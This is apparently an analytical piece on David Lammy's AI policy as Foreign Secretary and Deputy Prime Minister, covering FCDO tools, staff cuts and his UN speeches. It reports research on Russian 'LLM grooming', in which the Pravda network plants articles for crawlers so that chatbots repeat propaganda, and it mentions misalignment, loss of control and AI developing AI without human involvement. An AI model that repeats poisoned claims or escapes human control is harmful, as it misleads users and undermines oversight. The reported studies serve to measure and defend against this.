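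The consular service, which helps British people in trouble abroad, has a more clearly defined use for AI. It receives about 100,000 written enquiries a year, about matters such as lost passports and marriage overseas, and replies used to take up to several days. Apolitical's *consular digital triage* describes a system in which a language model matches each enquiry to a reply that officials have already approved. The model does not write the answer, so it has little chance to invent one, and anyone who needs more help can still reach a person. Lammy can take little credit for the idea, since Cavanaugh's *UK bets big on AI-driven diplomatic services* was describing the work in 2024. A separate tool for letters to the department finds earlier replies on the same subject, but according to the FCDO's official record of the tool, staff still write and sign off the responses.

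The data science team also exists. An FCDO job advertisement, *Lead Data Scientist*, places a Data Science and Innovation Unit in a Centre for Data Analysis "at the centre of FCDO", which is close to Lammy's wording at Locarno. The published accounts do not show how large the team is or which decisions it has changed.

There is less sign of the unit Lammy imagined in Singapore. The closest matches in the FCDO report are the "use of technology for crisis early-warning", which the report lists among its precautions but does not describe, and a new Planning Committee of senior officials, which met four times in the year to look further ahead. During the Middle East crisis of spring 2026, more than 178,000 British nationals and dependants registered with the department, which said better data had given it "real-time insight". That insight helps in running an evacuation, but it comes after a crisis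 has begun.

Lammy had promised a "sovereign, AI-enabled foreign policy", but in June 2026 Malhotra told Parliament that Copilot was the only generative AI tool cleared for use in the department, which left staff dependent on one American company. Scale Factory, a contractor, describes a partial remedy in *Building a security cleared AI capability at the FCDO*. It says it trained consultants and helped set up an "Agent Factory" so that the department could build AI tools without relying on a vendor, though the company is advertising its own work. A single supplier is easier to secure than several, and Copilot had passed the government's security checks. Even so, the department remains far from having the kind of public expertise Lammy had admired in Singapore.

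### Money, staff and old computers

In Singapore Lammy said the government "is investing £290 million" in reforming the department. Days earlier its top official, Oliver Robbins, had told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the money would pay for reshaping the workforce as well as for digital systems, and that most of it would arrive in the two financial years from April 2026. West described its purpose as "capability-building and digital tools". None of the three said how much was for AI.

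Robbins also told MPs that the department would have to cut between 15 and 25 per cent of its staff by 2029. On the March 2025 headcount of 17,326, that means roughly 2,600 to 4,300 people. He said this was because the budget for running costs would stay at about £1.5 billion a year while prices rose. He did not claim that AI would do the work of those who left. He hoped that a larger share of the remaining staff would serve overseas.

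Lammy wrote in his foreword to the FCDO's annual report for 2024–25 that AI could free staff to spend "even more time forging connections all over the world". The first year's figures do not show this happening, though they are early and most of the £290 million was still to come. Between March 2025 and March 2026 the share of UK-based staff posted abroad rose from 27 to 29 per cent, according to the National Audit Office's *Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office 2024-25* (2025) and the department's next annual report. The share rose because fewer of these staff were working in Britain. Their total number fell from 8,152 to 7,618, while the number abroad stayed at about 2,200. Some 400 staff left through a voluntary exit scheme, and total headcount fell by 4 per cent.

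The department's computers are a further constraint. The department has finished installing Osprey, its standard IT platform, worldwide, which gives new tools a common base. Rutley (2023), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, told Parliament that it had one old system in the government's highest risk category in late 2023. Old systems made up an estimated 28 per cent of central government's systems in 2024, slightly more than the year before, according to Clark (2025), in *Government Departments*. The NAO reported that the Foreign Office plans to save £76 million a year by 2028–29, partly by removing such systems.

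Hackers broke into the department's systems in October 2025, a month after Lammy left. The minister Chris Bryant confirmed the attack in December and said it was "not clear" who was responsible, although The Sun had blamed a Chinese group (Computer Weekly, *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack*, 2025). The government assessed the risk to personal data as low. No published account connects the attack with AI, but it is relevant to Lammy's plan because a unit that reads all the information a foreign ministry holds would be a very attractive target. The department's internal auditors gave only limited assurance about its controls in both 2024–25 and 2025–26, partly because its systems and information did not support proper oversight.

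### Partners "within a perimeter of values"

Lammy told his Singapore audience that only the United States and China were big enough to build every capability they needed. He said Britain and its partners should therefore align standards, share tools and develop models together, "within a perimeter of values". He called the relationship with the United States "foundational". He wanted to cooperate with the EU on AI through foreign and security policy as well as regulation, and planned to raise this with Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief.

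Lammy did not say which countries could take part. Democracy cannot be the criterion, since he also hoped to extend cooperation on "AI-enabled foreign policy" to other Indo-Pacific partners, and spoke warmly of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members include the one-party states of Vietnam and Laos. The choice of partners matters more for diplomatic tools than for most software, because a shared model for predicting crises would need sensitive information from its users, and each would learn something about how the others see the world. Britain already shares intelligence on that scale with the United States, but not with India or ASEAN.

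Britain's existing partnerships were useful for research, trade and setting norms, but none gave its diplomats a shared tool of the kind Lammy proposed. He had launched the Technology Security Initiative in Delhi in July 2024, within three weeks of taking office. The British and Indian national security advisers oversee it, and besides the fields already mentioned it covers critical minerals, biotechnology and advanced materials. In October 2025, after Lammy had left the Foreign Office, Keir Starmer and Narendra Modi agreed to set up a joint AI centre under the initiative. Of Britain's links with ASEAN, Lammy pointed to work on AI for development and an AI innovation summit planned for later in 2025. With Singapore, Britain had co-hosted a 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI.

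## The UN speeches of September 2025 and the last months in government

James Kariuki, Britain's deputy permanent representative to the UN, spoke for the country when the Security Council discussed AI in December 2024. Lammy was Foreign Secretary at the time but did not speak. He gave his two UN speeches on AI in September 2025, as Deputy Prime Minister.

In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki had already listed better decisions, early warning and emergency planning among AI's benefits, and said Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the UN's request. He gave one sentence to the risk that AI could escalate conflicts. Lammy also described these benefits but said much more about the dangers.

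### The singularity and superintelligence

Six weeks before he addressed the UN Security Council, while still Foreign Secretary, Lammy spoke at the Locarno Film Festival in Switzerland. In *The Spirit of Locarno*, Lammy (2025) said technology leaders in Silicon Valley talked about "the singularity", which he defined as the moment when change has gone so far that a post-human era begins. He thought it was "a long way off" and might never come. The word more often means the point at which AI systems improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict the results. On 24 September, Lammy told the Council that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, was "on the horizon".

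The two remarks are about different things, so they need not show a change of mind. The world could have superintelligence without a post-human era if an AI system outperformed the best scientists but still needed people to build its hardware, run its experiments and decide what it should work on. The phrase "on the horizon" also doesn't specify a date, and Lammy already expected very capable systems in March, when he told British businesses that the world was moving towards artificial general intelligence. A minister also has less reason to sound urgent at a film festival than at the Security Council.

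Many people who expect a singularity think superintelligent systems would cause it by taking over AI research. A minister who believes superintelligence is close therefore has a reason to ask who will control it. Lammy told the Council only that it would be able to "operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf", which assumes it will do what people want.

### The Security Council speech

Lammy's speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, was under 500 words long. He said AI could give peacekeepers better logistics, earlier warnings and real-time "sentiment analysis", software that estimates people's mood from what they write or say. He did not say how missions would use them. Denmark's delegate was more specific, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate. He or she said AI models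 could process data from satellites, drones and sensors, spot troop and artillery movements, and alert UN staff who now wait for manual reports. Sentiment analysis is a less convincing example. Algeria's foreign minister told the meeting that internet coverage in Africa was only 38 per cent, so software that reads online posts would miss many of the people whom missions there protect.

Lammy then warned of new chemical and biological weapons, "ultra accessible to malign actors", and of rampant disinformation. He also spoke of miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots "stirring conflict", but did not explain how AI would cause them. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, offered an explanation, saying that AI makes it politically easier to use force and gives leaders less time to decide, which leaves less room for diplomacy. He cited that year's fighting between India and Pakistan,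 in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time.

Lammy's answer to these threats was "resilience", which he called the only way forward and defined as learning to use AI tools and "embedding them safely in society". That is a sensible response to disinformation, because people can learn to check what they read. It does less about biological weapons, where governments need to stop attackers from getting a model's help, and it does not help nuclear powers avoid misreading each other. The institutions Lammy cited do more than his definition covers. The AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, and the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is in Britain, gathers the scientific evidence on risks.

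Lammy also said that "on current trends" AI could add "the equivalent of a new Japan" to world electricity consumption. He gave no source or date, but the comparison resembles an International Energy Agency projection from April 2025 that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. Data centres already used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, so the projected increase is a little over half of Japan's consumption, and some of it comes from computing other than AI. Lammy seems to have treated the projected total as an increase. His figure could still prove right later, since he set no deadline.

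### Loss of control, autonomous weapons and the American objection

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had briefed the Council before Lammy spoke. He told members that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". He picked out three risks from the report: the concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend. At its extreme, misalignment could lead to a permanent loss of control, and Bengio thought governments should plan for this even if it was unlikely. He asked for technology that would let countries verify one another's promises about AI, and supported international "red lines" against unacceptable risks.

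Lammy praised the report and named Bengio, but of these three risks he discussed only malicious use, not misalignment or loss of control. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, however, said it was essential that AI remain under human control, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the meeting, warned of a "dystopian future" if it did not. The UN press summary of the debate, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, reports that Portugal's president demanded human control over the use of force.

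António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Lammy endorsed neither proposal. He welcomed Guterres's report on military AI as a chance to build "new safeguards and guardrails" and to reaffirm international law. In *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Klare (2025) counted him among the speakers who called for "formal measures" to control military AI. This overstates what Lammy said, because safeguards can be voluntary and a government can reaffirm existing law without agreeing to a new treaty.

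Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke after Lammy and rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He described worries about "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI in general. The United States and Russia both have a veto, so the Council was unlikely to agree on anything binding, whatever Lammy had said. He could still have stated a British position on autonomous weapons or loss of control over AI, as smaller countries without a veto did on human control of weapons.

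### The General Assembly speech and AI for Development

The government published Lammy's speech to the General Assembly, *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation’s rights*, on 26 September. The speech began with Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, and roughly the second half was about AI. He was more hopeful than he had been at the Council. He described an AI stethoscope that detects heart conditions in seconds, and said leading scientists compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution "compressed into a decade".

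Here he linked AI to progressive realism. He said Britain took the world as it was without losing sight of "the world as it could be", and praised the UN's Global Digital Compact for combining progress with realism. He commended the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to assess the evidence for all countries, and welcomed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments.

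This was an advance on his 2024 essay, which had called for "global guardrails" without naming an institution to build them. It also put some distance between Britain and the United States. In February Britain had joined Washington in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, partly over "global governance", but now Lammy supported two UN bodies working on it. Neither body can bind a government. Klare reported that the dialogue's opening meeting, on 25 September, left out military uses of AI. Lammy backed the dialogue soon after that meeting, although he had warned the Council about escalation and new weapons.

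His description of who holds power over AI also moved closer to the evidence. At the Mansion House in June, he had argued that technology was making power "more diffuse". In September, he told the Assembly that AI's promise might spread but "for now it remains concentrated". His remedy was to "invest, invest, invest" and "partner, partner, partner".

Britain's main example was AI for Development, a programme that it launched with partners at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The programme pays for research laboratories, data and computing power in poorer countries. Kariuki had said in December 2024 that Britain had given £58 million, for laboratories in six African countries. Lammy spoke of ten African partners. In February 2026 the government announced three more projects:

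- a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages, for up to 700 million people
- a computing centre at the University of Cape Town, in partnership with Canada
- an observatory to support responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia

The new projects did not raise the £58 million total Britain had announced fourteen months earlier. The computing centre addresses a shortage, since Algeria's minister had told the Council that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Even so, £58 million across two continents is small compared with the task Lammy described.

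### Does Russia manipulate chatbots?

Lammy told the Assembly that authoritarian states, "notably Russia", were manipulating language models "so that chatbots answer in the voice of their propaganda". Russia may be trying to do this without succeeding, so the attempt and its effect need separate evidence.

There is good evidence of an attempt at what researchers call LLM grooming, which means planting falsehoods online so that a language model absorbs them in training or finds them when it searches the web. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, described the Pravda network, a group of websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In their account, the network writes more for the software that collects web pages than for human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in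 Moscow, had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI".

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study using tests from April 2025, found a much lower rate. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the disinformation and 8 per cent cited Pravda sites, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full prompts and for mixing answers that repeated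 a falsehood with answers that flagged it. Their own study was small, with only three prompts about widely debunked claims.

Later tests produced figures both above and below these two, largely because they asked different questions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported a study by the British think tank Demos that used lurid claims from a fake Russian human rights group, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Miller's *AI Manipulation* gives the sample as 3,000 answers. Of these, 16.6 per cent served the propagandists' interests, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers.

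The highest rate comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), where two models repeated contested claims in about 70 per cent of answers. But the researchers chose questions about known data voids, such as whether Russia had captured a village that mainstream media had not covered. Chatbots did well on more ordinary news questions. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

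Citing a Russian source is also different from repeating its claims. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18 per cent of answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network. Neutral questions produced such sources 11 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for questions demanding evidence for a pro-Russian view.

The largest study came from NATO's StratCom centre in Riga. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6 per cent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 per cent of English ones and 4.0 per cent of Latvian ones. Most of those citations were to open Russian state media and institutions, and only 1 per cent were to the Pravda network. These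 sources did not appear more often as the vote approached, so the researchers mainly blamed the way assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign. The sources also appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects, a pattern that data voids cannot explain. The answers were generally factual.

Lammy was right that Russia is trying to spread falsehoods through chatbots, but he overstated its success. Chatbots usually resist well-known falsehoods, though they do worse on obscure subjects and questions in Russian. Covert networks like Pravda are a small part of the problem, so sanctions on them would leave most of it in place. Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough either. When GDI blocked 191 sites for one model, the sites almost vanished from its searches, but its answers supported the false claims about as often as before.

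### Grok and the Delhi summit

In January 2026, while in the United States, Lammy complained to Vice-President JD Vance that users of Elon Musk's platform X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and children. According to The Independent's *JD Vance backs UK over ‘unacceptable’ sexualised AI images on X*, Lammy said afterwards that Vance "agreed with me that it was entirely unacceptable".

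This is Lammy's account, and it covers the images but not Britain's possible response. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said she would support the regulator, Ofcom, if it blocked X. Musk called the British government "fascist", and a Republican congresswoman threatened sanctions against Starmer and Britain if a block went ahead. Vance was known to oppose tight AI regulation, and he could condemn the images without accepting a British ban. Lammy's friendship with him was still of some use, because it gave ministers a sympathetic comment from the White House while other Trump allies were attacking them.

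The next month Lammy, with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, led the British delegation to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) put growth, jobs and public services first, though Lammy also asked for "robust and fair safety standards". On 20 February, at a session on languages, he focused on who benefits from AI rather than whether people can control it. PTI's *UK Deputy PM* reported that he described two paths, one in which AI takes power and opportunity from people and "sadly divides us", and another in which it helps to solve problems for everyone.

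That same day, however, he and Narayan announced £27 million for the Alignment Project, an AI Security Institute fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* warned that without progress, powerful models "could act in ways that are difficult to anticipate or control". Bengio, who had described this danger to the Council, sat on the project's advisory board. In his statement, Lammy said only that safety should be "baked into" AI from the start.

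The institute had launched the project the previous summer, so Lammy was announcing its expansion, not a policy of his own. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Their support pays for research that might not happen otherwise, but it also makes outside researchers partly dependent on the companies whose systems they study. The alignment fund is also modest compared with private investment in British AI, which the government said at the same summit had exceeded £100 billion since mid-2024. The fund equals less than three pence for every £100 of that investment.

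Lammy does not appear to have made a public statement on AI since he left government in July 2026. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister who removed him, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under its four guardrails, people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In an exchange published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read from a new letter by the AI Security Institute, which said that companies were "now using AI to build their next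 models" and might eventually do so without human involvement. Burnham began with loss of control, which Lammy had left out of his Council speech fourteen months earlier. Burnham had newer evidence, but Bengio had told the Council before Lammy spoke that companies were starting to use AI for AI research and that this could speed up progress.
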